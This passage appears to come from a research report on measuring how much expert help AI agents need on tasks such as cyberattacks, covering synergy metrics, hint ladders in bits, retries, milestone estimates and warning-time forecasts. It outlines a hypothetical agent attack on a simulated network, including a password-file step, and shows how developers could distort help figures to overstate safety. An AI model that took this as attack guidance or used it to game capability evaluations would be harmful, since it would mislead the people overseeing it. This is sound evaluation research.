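*T* − *A* = share of cases rescued − share of cases spoiled

A rescue is a case where the AI's answer is wrong but the final decision is right, and a spoiled case is one where a right AI answer is followed by a wrong final decision. The number of rescues minus the number of spoiled cases gives the person's net contribution. Uplift is calculated the same way, using the person's first answer instead of the AI's. A team shows synergy only if both differences are positive.

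Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven clinical studies and found synergy in three. In one of these, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of colorectal lesions. By the published counts, the AI was wrong and the final decision right in 11.3% of all cases, while the AI was right and the final decision wrong in 4.0%. Human help therefore raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. For radiologists reading knee scans, the corresponding figures were 13.1% and 16.1%, so the team did 3 points worse than the AI alone.

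In the four studies without synergy, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, whose main problem was that they ignored its good advice. In one study, Campagner and colleagues counted 238 cases in which radiologists kept a wrong answer despite correct advice from the AI, but only 21 in which they abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one. The other three studies show the same imbalance, which suggests a different cause from the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues describe, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. An expert who overrules a capable agent could also be ignoring good advice.

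The clinicians made one yes-or-no decision per case, while an agent makes many decisions in a run. Evaluators can still count rescued and spoiled tasks, as long as people help on a random sample of tasks, not just those the agent failed. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* gives another reason to look for spoiled tasks. In 1,482 sessions with simulated human collaborators, adding relevant collaborators could lower performance when the team had no good way to coordinate.

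### Statistical models of joint performance

Evaluators who want to know how well a team does still have to test the team, because the two solo results predict *T* only roughly. Chang and colleagues tried to calculate *T* from the solo results for each question in their study. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the actual results when users answered first, and 0.63 when users went straight to the AI. The solo results therefore accounted for only about 30 to 40% of the variation between questions, though some of the rest was measurement noise.

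One reason is that skill at a task differs from skill at using AI for it. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, separate the two with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form,

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(ability − difficulty))

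A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Because the statistical model accounts for difficulty, people who happened to get easier questions do not look more able just because of that.

Riedl and Weidmann model each person as having two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. They fitted the model to data from 667 people and found that the two abilities were distinct. People who were better at inferring what others know and adapting to it did better when working with AI but not when working alone. An expert's solo success rate may therefore be a poor guide to how well that person will steer an agent, so evaluators should test potential helpers with an agent before choosing them.

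Riedl and Weidmann also report that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B by 23. They call this synergy, but the figures compare people with and without AI, so they measure uplift. *ChatBench* used the same two models and seemingly the same kind of questions, so the studies may share data and should not count as independent confirmation.

The method may work less well for expert-steered agents. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which researchers developed the standard methods. A cyber evaluation with six experts and 20 tasks would also provide far less data than 667 people did, so its estimates of each expert's two abilities would be very uncertain.

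In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) take a more general approach. They divide the information that a person and an AI provide about the outcome into four parts: what only the person provides, what only the AI provides, what both provide (redundancy), and what is available only from the two together (synergy).

For example, suppose a lock opens only when two switches are in the same position, and each switch is set at random. Seeing one switch tells you nothing about whether the lock will open, but seeing both tells you for certain, so all the information is synergistic. If two people could each see a light showing whether the lock is open, all the information would be redundant.

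Researchers can measure how much information each partner provides alone and how much they provide together. Those three measurements do not determine the four parts, so researchers also have to choose a definition of redundancy. The result therefore depends partly on a convention, as the Shapley split does. Riedl and Rosas define redundancy as the smaller of the two solo amounts and acknowledge that no definition is best in every case.

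They reduce this dependence by looking at hard questions that the AI could not answer alone. There, people have little information of their own and the AI has almost none, so little information can be redundant or come from the AI alone. Users still did better on these questions with AI than without it, which is fairly good evidence that they did more than copy its answers. But some of the improvement could have come from thinking about a question a second time. A comparison group that reconsidered its answers without AI would show how much.

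Riedl and Rosas also count it as synergy when an AI prompts people to use knowledge they already had but did not apply on their own. By the same reasoning, the hacking agent's work on the random-number calls would count as synergy, because the agent did it only after the helper prompted it to inspect more code. Evaluators who see elicitation as bringing out a model's existing abilities would instead credit that work to the model. The choice of label does not affect a claim that the model is unable to do the work, because an attacker who knew when to give the same prompt could get the same result.

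## Measuring capability by the help an agent needs

Evaluators can record the least help an agent needs to succeed, so they do not have to divide the credit for an assisted success between the agent and its helper. This measure distinguishes agents that would all score zero working alone.

Measuring the help an agent needs could also give developers earlier warning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind maps capability thresholds to measurable test scores and prepares safeguards according to when it expects a model to reach them. A success rate that stays at zero is a poor basis for such a forecast, but the amount of help the agent needs may already be falling.

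An agent's results vary from run to run, so a definition of "the least help" has to specify a success rate. One reasonable definition is the smallest amount of help with which the agent succeeds in at least half of its runs. Evaluators could also plot the success rate for every amount of help they try. METR (2026) lists capability metrics that use similar curves, which show how the scores of an agent and a human change as each spends more money, tokens or time.

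### Five units of help

Suppose an agent attacks a simulated company network. It completes seven routine steps alone but gets stuck at three others. It keeps attacking the web server instead of the office computers, it overlooks a file in which the backup program stores passwords, and it does not recognise which password opens the protected server. An expert gives it a hint each time, and the agent recovers the secret string.

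| Unit | Result in this run | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of interventions | 3 | One message can contain a whole attack plan |
| Expert minutes | 10 | A faster expert makes the agent look more capable |
| Level on a fixed ladder of hints | Level 3 of 4 at the hardest step | The levels are not equally far apart |
| Share of milestones done unaided | 7 of 10 | Adding easy milestones raises the share |
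| Bits of missing information | 7 | The figure depends on success rates that may be too low to measure |

People could distort these figures in either direction. A developer claiming that its agent can't do a task benefits if the agent seems to need a lot of help, while a company selling the agent benefits if it seems to need little. Either could change the number of interventions without changing what the expert tells the agent, by splitting one hint into five messages or putting three hints in one message.

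Expert minutes are harder to manipulate in this way, but they don't measure how much skill the help took. The few minutes that a GTG-1002 operator spent on one phase could have gone to routine approvals or to a decision that saved the attack. Evaluators also have to decide whether to count time spent watching, since an expert might follow a run for six hours and give only one ten-second hint.

### Fixed ladders of hints

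A ladder of hints is a series of messages that reveal more and more of the solution. For the password file, it might be:

- **Level 0:** no hint
- **Level 1:** "Look again at the programs on this machine."
- **Level 2:** "One of these programs stores passwords."
- **Level 3:** "The backup program keeps its passwords in a readable file."
- **Level 4:** the location of the file and the command that opens it

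The evaluators write the messages before testing any agent, so every agent gets the same help. They should start a new run for each level, so that an agent given a stronger hint does not also get more time.

Evaluators should also test each hint level more than once. ARTEMIS had only one attempt at each level on the university network, too few to show whether a stronger hint had really done worse than a weaker one.

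A ladder works for comparing agents on the same task, but not for comparing tasks, because level 2 may reveal nearly everything in one puzzle and almost nothing in another. Whoever writes the ladder can also affect the result by leaving a large gap between two levels. An agent that needs slightly more help than level 1 then has to take a hint that reveals the answer.

### Missing information in bits

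Measuring hints in bits puts different hints on a common scale. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent must choose one of 16 files and has no idea which is right, four such answers are enough, because each halves the number of files that remain. Without help, the agent would have a 1 in 16 chance of picking the right file.

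More generally, if the agent takes the needed step with probability *p*, then

missing information = −log₂ *p* bits

A step that the agent always takes requires no bits, and a step that it takes once in 1,000 attempts requires about ten. The value of a hint follows from how much it changes that probability:

value of a hint = log₂(*p* with the hint / *p* without it)

A misleading hint therefore has a negative value.

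Suppose the agent in the example takes the three difficult steps with these probabilities:

| Step | Probability unaided | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the office computers | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Find the password file | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| Choose the right password | 1/4 | 2 bits |

If the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply and the bits add up. The agent lacks seven bits, so it succeeds alone in 1/2 × 1/16 × 1/4 = 1/128 of its attempts, or about 0.8%. An evaluator who ran it ten times would have a 92% chance of seeing only failures.

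Evaluators can also limit an expert's help in bits. If the expert may only answer the agent's questions with yes or no, seven answers provide at most seven bits. A harness could replace the expert with coin flips, which would match all seven answers in one of every 128 runs on average. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs with the expert would therefore succeed in at least 0.8/128, or about 0.6%, of runs with coin flips.

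### Retries as a substitute for hints

A success rate of 1 in 128 sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (127/128)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 54%

*Pass@k* is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes it as an optimistic bound on what a model can do. But it is close to the figure that matters for an attacker who can recognise success. An attacker trying passwords on a server, for example, can see which one works and ignore the failures.

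Retries can therefore replace hints when success is easy to check. In the example, the four-bit hint about the password file raises the success rate from 1/128 to 1/8, which reduces the average number of attempts needed from 128 to 8. An attacker without the expert could get the same result by making 16 times as many attempts. In general, a hint worth *b* bits reduces the average number of attempts by a factor of 2*ᵇ*. Anyone who can make a few hundred attempts can do without a seven-bit hint, but replacing a 20-bit hint would take about a million, so an expert would still be valuable in that case.

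Retries help even more if the agent keeps its progress. An agent that is sent back to the first of the three difficult steps after every failure needs an average of 196 attempts at individual steps to finish, compared with 2 + 16 + 4 = 22 if it can retry the step it failed.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that the agent always succeeds on one network in 128 and always fails on the others, perhaps because it knows only one backup program. Its average success rate is still 1/128, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen network have the same 0.8% chance of success as one attempt. On a network where the agent always fails, a hint could work when no number of retries would. Retries also help little if failed logins lock the account.

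### Why the missing information is hard to estimate

The formula requires *p*, the agent's success rate, which is hardest to measure on the tasks that worry evaluators most. If an agent fails 100 times out of 100, evaluators can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3%. That means it lacks at least five bits, but it could lack six or thirty. Showing that it lacks at least 20 would take about three million straight failures.

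The probability also depends on the particular set-up, not on the model or the task alone. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) defines it for a fixed agent configuration and grader, so a better harness can reduce the number of missing bits without any change to the model. According to the same paper, an average over tasks does not show how much their success probabilities differ. In its example, the agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on three-quarters of the tasks and 0.8 on the rest, for an average of 0.35. Ten attempts at each task would solve about 92% of them, compared with 99% if every task had a probability of 0.35.

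Experts can also easily underestimate how much information a hint contains, because its length is a poor guide to its value. If "The backup program keeps its passwords in a readable file" raised the agent's chance of finding the file from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, it would be worth about nine bits. The agent would also learn that it has reached a useful machine and can stop looking elsewhere. The timing of a message can also be a hint, as with "go on".

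*Automating ML for Science* (2026) gives an example of how much one idea can help an agent. In four three-day runs on scientific modelling problems, agents spent most of their time on small adjustments that achieved little. The only very large improvement came when Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, thought of using a neural network's answer as the starting point for a separate solver, which reduced the error measure by 99.5%. On another problem, 60 extra hours of work made Codex's results worse on data it had not seen. An expert could have explained the successful idea in one sentence, but Codex found it without help, so some other runs might have found it too.

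To estimate the value of a hint, evaluators should run the whole task with and without it instead of judging the hint's text. If the agent never succeeds without the hint, they can only estimate a minimum for its value.

### Google DeepMind's milestone and expert-choice methods

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published two methods for estimating success rates too low to measure directly. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested both in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024).

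The milestone method divides a task into stages. Evaluators start the agent at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, for example by giving it a solution that a person wrote. They then multiply the success rates of the stages. On the invented task, 100 complete runs would produce less than one success on average. But 100 attempts at each difficult step would produce about 50, 6 and 25 successes, which is enough for a rough estimate.

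Højmark and colleagues tested this method on ten tasks with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The estimates were good when they counted a run as successful only if the agent completed every milestone in the prescribed order. When they counted any correct final answer, the estimates were clearly too low for seven of the ten tasks. On a puzzle hunt through a series of folders, for instance, the estimate was 39%, but the agent succeeded 79% of the time. The method leaves out successes in which the agent skips milestones, reorders them or finds another route. This is dangerous when the estimate is used to support an inability claim, because the agent can be more capable than the estimate suggests.

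The other method measures expert help in bits. At every step, the model generates several possible actions, and the evaluators rank them from most to least probable according to the model. An expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If it is number *i* on the list, the help counts as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits, so the first action counts as one bit and the third as about 3.6. The estimated success rate is 2 to the power of minus the total number of bits across all steps.

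Unlike the definition −log₂ *p*, this method counts at least one bit for every step, even one the agent would always have taken. One of the ten tasks only required the agent to submit the number 1 and keep doubling it. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the method's estimate was 0.4%, which is what eight steps at one bit each would give. On the invented network, the seven routine steps alone would lower the estimate by a factor of 128.

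Højmark and colleagues conclude that no formula can convert these bit counts into reliable success rates. An easy task with enough trivial steps added can reach the same count as a hard one, although agents still solve it far more often. Evaluators could avoid the minimum bit count per step by having the expert judge all the proposed actions. If 12 of 16 would make progress, *p* is about 0.75 and the step adds 0.4 bits. Evaluators would still rely on the expert to recognise unfamiliar approaches that might work.

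### What forty failures can support

Milestone tests can also produce only failures. On one of Phuong's four-milestone tasks, two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. The team reported an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 for the chance that one complete attempt would succeed.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how many attempts an agent could make while the same forty failures still supported 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing was at most 1%. They counted each try at a milestone as one attempt. The limit was 185 attempts if a failure erased all progress, but only ten if the agent kept each milestone it had passed. A developer could therefore greatly overstate a model's safety by reporting its chance of finishing in a single run when the agent can save its work.

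Both limits are valid only if the agent is no more likely to pass any milestone in real use than it was in the test, whatever happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues allow user guidance only if it does not raise those chances. Expert guidance is meant to raise them, so forty unguided failures are weak evidence of how an agent would do with a skilled operator. The condition can also fail if the agent learns from earlier attempts, or if the prepared starting points differ from the situations it reaches by itself.

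### Partial progress in newer benchmarks

Some benchmarks published in 2026 give agents credit for parts of long tasks. They show how the share of milestones an agent completes can mislead, though they do not measure help directly. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) has 46 command-line tasks. The strongest model, Grok 4.5, earned 51% of the available credit on average but reached at least 95% on only 13 tasks. Most models did not earn full credit on any task.

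*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on everyday computer work, found that giving a model more computation mostly increased its partial credit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both earned about 49%, but Claude Opus models were better at turning partial progress into finished tasks. None of the models compared finished any of the longest tasks, which took more than 163 minutes.

An agent that earns half the credit on a task might need one hint to finish it, or a dozen. To find out, evaluators would have to give it the missing steps one at a time and see when it could finish. They should also report which steps it missed, because an attacker may be able to supply a routine step but not one that requires expertise.

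### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Companies can also grade ordinary work by how much people contribute to it. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than 60 tasks in AI research and rates current systems on each from 0 to 5. At level 3, the AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. At level 5, it works with little or no human involvement.

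Anthropic used this scale for its R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined Slack messages and other internal records and found that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

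The 26% is not a rate of autonomous success, because a level 4 project may still depend on an idea from a supervisor who corrects Claude once a day. The index also records how much help people gave, not how much Claude needed. Staff might supervise work that Claude could have finished alone, or delegate more as they get used to it. Some of the rise since February could therefore reflect changes in how people work at Anthropic, although a rise this large in six months probably also reflects better models.

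The index is also Anthropic's rating of its own product. Epoch AI calls its own scores "quite subjective". Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey, from one of the company's risk reports, for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Work records avoid some of these problems, but they may omit a conversation in which a researcher told Claude what to try next.

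Other organisations' levels are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. Mayoral-Vilches also grades cybersecurity tools from 0 to 5, but he does not give level 5 to any system whose actions a person can veto, whereas Epoch AI allows a little human involvement. He also reserves level 4 for tools that can fix security flaws as well as exploit them. An agent that could break into networks without any help might remain at level 3 because it could not fix the flaws it exploited.

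Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees. The evaluators could check the ratings against the original records. To find out how much of the supervision Claude needed, they could also rerun a random sample of level 4 tasks with nobody correcting Claude, then ask reviewers to compare the new results with the originals without knowing which had human help.

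## Whether assisted success predicts autonomous success

If an agent can finish a task today only with an expert's help, a later model may finish it alone. Assisted runs could therefore give early warning even to a developer whose threshold covers only what a model does by itself, as OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks does. Success in an expert-steered run would not put the model over that threshold, but it would help the developer estimate how long it has to prepare. Assisted runs give no such warning for thresholds that cover people using the model, because assisted success is already the dangerous event.

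### The arithmetic of the warning time

Suppose an agent working alone can finish tasks that take a human expert two hours, and with help it can finish eight-hour tasks. If the length of task that agents can finish alone doubles every four months, they will reach eight hours after two doublings, eight months later than the assisted agent did.

Write *k* for the factor by which help lengthens the tasks an agent can finish, and *D* for the doubling time. After *t* months, agents working alone can finish tasks 2^(*t*/*D*) times as long as today's. They catch up with today's assisted agent when 2^(*t*/*D*) = *k*, so

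warning time = log₂(*k*) × *D*

With *k* = 4 and *D* = 4 months, the result is 2 × 4 = 8 months. Each doubling of *k* adds only one doubling time, so help that let agents complete tasks eight times as long would give 12 months. Task length here means the time a human expert would need, not the time an agent can keep working by itself, as METR explains about its own measure.

The formula holds only under four conditions:

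- help lengthens dangerous tasks by the same factor as the tasks in the test;
- the doubling time stays the same throughout the warning period;
- later models acquire whatever the helper supplied, as quickly as they acquire everything else;
- evaluators use the same success rate for the assisted agent and the agent alone.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Assume that the odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long. An agent with even odds on two-hour tasks then has odds of 1 to 4 on eight-hour tasks, which is a 20% success rate. If help quadruples the length of task it can do, its success rate on eight-hour tasks rises to 50%. The eight months are the time the agent takes to get from 20% to 50% on its own. A developer that considers a 10% success rate dangerous would get no warning if it waited for the assisted agent to reach 50%. It would have to notice when the assisted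 agent reached 10%, and it would need 22 expert-steered runs for a 90% chance of seeing even one success at that rate.

Under the same assumption, evaluators can estimate *k* from published success rates, because help that lets an agent complete tasks *k* times as long also multiplies its odds of success by *k*. In the William & Mary hacking contest, the best agent solved 12 of 17 challenges without the developers' help and 14 with it, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9. In the 2024 study *AutoPenBench*, the success rate rose from 21% without help to 64% with it, which multiplies the odds by about 6.5. With a doubling time of four months, the warning would be about 4 months in the first case and 11 in the second. Both figures are rough. The contest estimate depends on two extra successes, and the odds may fall faster with task length than assumed, which would make the warning shorter.

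### Estimates of the doubling time

The best-known estimate comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which reports that the length of software tasks that agents can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports faster growth since 2024, with a doubling time of 109 days on METR's older set of tasks and 89 days on its newer one.

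For cyber tasks, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave eight months as an upper bound, and AISI later lowered its estimate to 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated 4.2 months from METR's software results.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Warning time if *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 16 months |
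| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* | 7 months | 14 months |
| AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 9.4 months |
| AISI's calculation from METR's results | 4.2 months | 8.4 months |
| METR, since 2024, older tasks | 109 days | 7.2 months |
| METR, since 2024, newer tasks | 89 days | 5.9 months |

The doubling time also depends on how much computing power evaluators allow. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper when each agent can use 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. A trend that much steeper would shorten an eight-month warning to five months.

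The pace may have changed again during 2026. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most useful. If growth in task length sped up in proportion, an eight-month warning based on the older pace would shrink to four months.

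A forum post, *METR time horizons*, argues that the fast doubling will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) takes up a sizeable share of computing power. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, though it said it had little confidence in this conclusion.

Whether benchmark trends apply to real work is also disputed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whereas benchmark trends suggest hours. This difference does not affect the warning time, because the formula does not include a starting length. Naam also finds that the task length for 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted, which is more relevant to the warning time. If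 dangerous tasks are more like this messy work than like benchmark tasks, the warning could be much longer than the table suggests.

Even an agent's present ability is hard to measure precisely. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans a factor of 13, or nearly four doublings, which is about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. Some of this error would cancel if evaluators ran the same tasks with and without help, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise both scores.

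### Partial success on a simulated network

Results on AISI's 32-step simulated network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours, look like the kind of progress the early-warning argument predicts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

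An evaluator who counted steps could have seen that a complete attack was getting closer. But no one helped any of these agents, so the series shows that partial success came before full success, not that assisted success came before autonomous success. Opus 4.6 might have finished the attack if an expert had helped it past the step where it usually stopped. It might equally have got stuck again on the steps that followed.

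If AISI had tried this when Opus 4.6 came out in February and the agent had finished with help, the warning would have come about two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. This is only one case, and evaluators might have gotten an earlier model through the network with more help, but it suggests that eight months of warning is far from guaranteed.

OpenAI's cyber tests show a similar sequence. Sol produced parts of exploits in July 2026, and Astra received a Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI had not reported a test in which experts helped Sol finish an exploit, so this too is a move from partial to full success, rather than from assisted to autonomous success.

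Release dates are also a poor starting point for measuring the warning time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, includes training experiments with Astra-class models from 20 July onwards. An expert-steered test of Sol at its release would therefore have given warning of a successor that was already in training.

### Interventions in OpenAI's research

In September, OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, more than half of its agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was unclear. The figure doesn't show how often the interventions were necessary, because the agents might have corrected some of their mistakes if researchers had waited.

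A November update, also called *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), covers tasks that agents completed on their own. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks and from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks. The two reports are consistent with agents starting to do alone what they recently did with help.

They do not show it, however, because OpenAI did not follow the same tasks over time. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026) reports the company's warning that part of the increase may reflect changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. This effect could be large, because the agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers went from delegating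 equal numbers of each to three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the overall success rate would rise from 52% to about 66% with no improvement in the agents.

### Forecasting from elicitation

Expert help is one of several ways to get an early look at a later model's abilities. The AI Security Institute says in its protocol that elicitation experiments in general show promise for forecasting, because what a model does at its best today may indicate what later models will do routinely. It calls such forecasting an area of continuing interest and does not present a tested method.

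Its measurements at different token limits show how such a forecast might work. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability from about 2 hours to 14. If task length doubles every four months, the warning formula converts this sevenfold increase into about 11 months of warning. An evaluator who tested agents at the higher limit now would see what agents at the lower limit should be able to do in about 11 months. Raising the limit also avoids the need to judge how much a human helper contributed.

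The institute's comparison of the elicitation gain to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute can also be converted into time. If developers quadrupled their training compute every year, a fivefold increase would take about 14 months and a twentyfold increase about 26. Better training methods would shorten both periods.

One set of AISI results tests part of this idea, although it concerns harnesses, not human help. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, AISI compared the strongest models in a basic harness with the strongest agents in the best harnesses outside developers had built. In late 2024, the better harness raised the success rate by almost 40%. Historically, even the newest model in a basic harness did not match the previous generation's best agent.

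Good elicitation on this benchmark therefore revealed performance that models took more than one generation to reach without it. The results do not show how much more, because the comparison does not follow each agent until a model with a basic setup matched it. AISI has since seen the gap narrow, but it cannot tell whether harnesses now matter less or the benchmark has become too easy.

### The missing study

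No published study appears to have followed the same tasks from assisted success to autonomous success. RAND's work on cyberattacks comes closest in design, but in it autonomous success mostly followed assisted failure. Nearly all the trial's participants failed the harder attacks when working with chatbots, and a few months later Claude Code completed those attacks almost unaided. But many of the participants were novices, and the later test used newer models and an agent instead of chatbots, so skilled people working with an agent might have succeeded first.

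Researchers could run a proper test fairly cheaply. They would record which tasks an agent fails alone but completes with an expert, and how much help each one takes. They would then give the same tasks to every new model without help, keeping the harness and token limit the same. Two counts would matter:

- the tasks once completed with help that a later agent completes alone within the predicted time;
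- the tasks a later agent completes alone although its predecessor failed them even with help.

If the first count is low, assisted success is a poor predictor and will cause false alarms. If the second is high, agents often become dangerous without warning. The 33 tasks in *AutoPenBench* would be a convenient place to start because the paper reported assisted results in 2024. Researchers would have to check that newer models had not seen the solutions in training.

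Such a test should cover many tasks, since performance on a single task can fall from one model to the next. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test set. Even if the overall trend continues, an agent may complete a particular attack with help today and its successor may still be unable to complete it alone.

### Skills that models may gain last

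People who help an agent tend to supply what it lacks, which may be the ability that improves most slowly. If so, the general doubling time is the wrong one to use. For example, if an expert contributes judgement, and models' judgement doubles only every 12 months by some suitable measure, a fourfold gain from help gives 24 months of warning rather than the 8 months implied by the general doubling time.

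Experiments on AI research partly support this objection. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a test that gave agents six days and thousands of dollars in computing credit to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both results. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them based on poor data, and did not return to more promising ideas after criticism. Both stopped with over half of their budget unspent. An attentive supervisor could have told them to continue, but choosing the better direction would have required an expert.

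OpenAI's experience is similar. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments. Infobae reports that researchers working on GPT-6 Astra's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

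Cybersecurity provides a stronger counterexample. Sol was limited mainly by its judgement about which flaws to pursue, yet within two months OpenAI had a model that built complete exploits without expert advice. The next model can therefore have a skill that seems to require a human expert.

If judgement does improve slowly, warnings based on the general trend will come too early. Early warnings are safer than late ones, but a developer that restricts a model after every assisted success may give up a lot to guard against dangers that are still years away.

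### Models that skip the assisted stage

The formula describes smooth growth, but developers release models one at a time. If a new model improves by more than the factor *k*, an agent may go from failing a task even with help to completing it alone. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. If help only doubles the length of task an agent can finish, a jump of that size would leave no warning between releases. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, so the real jump could have been smaller or larger.

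A jump can also occur between versions of the same model. The version of Mythos Preview tested in April could not finish AISI's Cooling Tower, a simulated network focused on industrial control technology, but the newer version completed it. A developer that does assisted runs only before a release would miss such a change. Testing every important training version would help, but it would require experts each time.

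### Whether the warning is long enough to act on

If evaluators test every three months, they may discover an assisted success up to three months late, which leaves as few as five of the eight months of warning. Confirming the result takes more of that time before anyone can respond.

A developer can restrict its own model quickly. When OpenAI saw preliminary evidence on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level, it required staff to run the model in more secure environments. OpenAI says the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59% in the following week. Outside defenders need longer because thousands of organisations may have to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

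Defenders get some extra time before the same ability appears in models that anyone can download. AISI found that recent downloadable models matched the cyber performance of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If defenders had eight months' warning before a leading closed model could do the task alone, they would have 12 to 15 months before a downloadable model could.

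Attackers with their own expert do not need to wait that long. If help adds as much to a downloadable model as to a closed one, a skilled group could complete the task four to seven months after the evaluators' assisted run. By the same figures, this is one to four months before even the leading closed model could complete it alone.

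## What assisted runs allow an inability claim to say

After its tests, a developer has to state what its model cannot do. That claim should cover only the people and conditions in the runs.

### Three claims about one agent

Suppose a developer tests a new agent on a simulated company network, where success means recovering a secret string from a protected server. The developer considers a 5% success rate dangerous, so it uses "cannot" to mean that the true rate is below 5%, and it wants 95% confidence in that.

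| Claim | Runs needed | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone cannot recover the string with this harness and 50 million tokens | 59 autonomous runs, all failures | One success in which nobody acted after the start |
| A person without security training cannot recover it with the agent in eight hours | 59 people with one run each, all failures | One such person recovers the string in time |
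| Two penetration testers with five years' experience and 20 hours' practice with the agent cannot recover it within 40 hours | 59 teams with one run each, all failures | One such team recovers the string by hour 40 |

(Penetration testers are professionals whom organisations hire to try to break into their networks.)

The developer has to show that the true rate is below 5%, and a single success in 59 runs raises the upper limit to about 8%. One success does not prove that the rate is above 5%, which would take at least seven successes. A developer that wants to allow for one success should plan 93 runs from the start.

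The claim about penetration testers requires by far the most staff time to support. Fifty-nine teams of two would spend 4,720 hours on the test. Ten teams would spend 800, but if all ten failed, their success rate could still be as high as 26%. The developer should then avoid the word "cannot" and write that none of ten teams succeeded within 40 hours, with an upper limit of 26% on the success rate.

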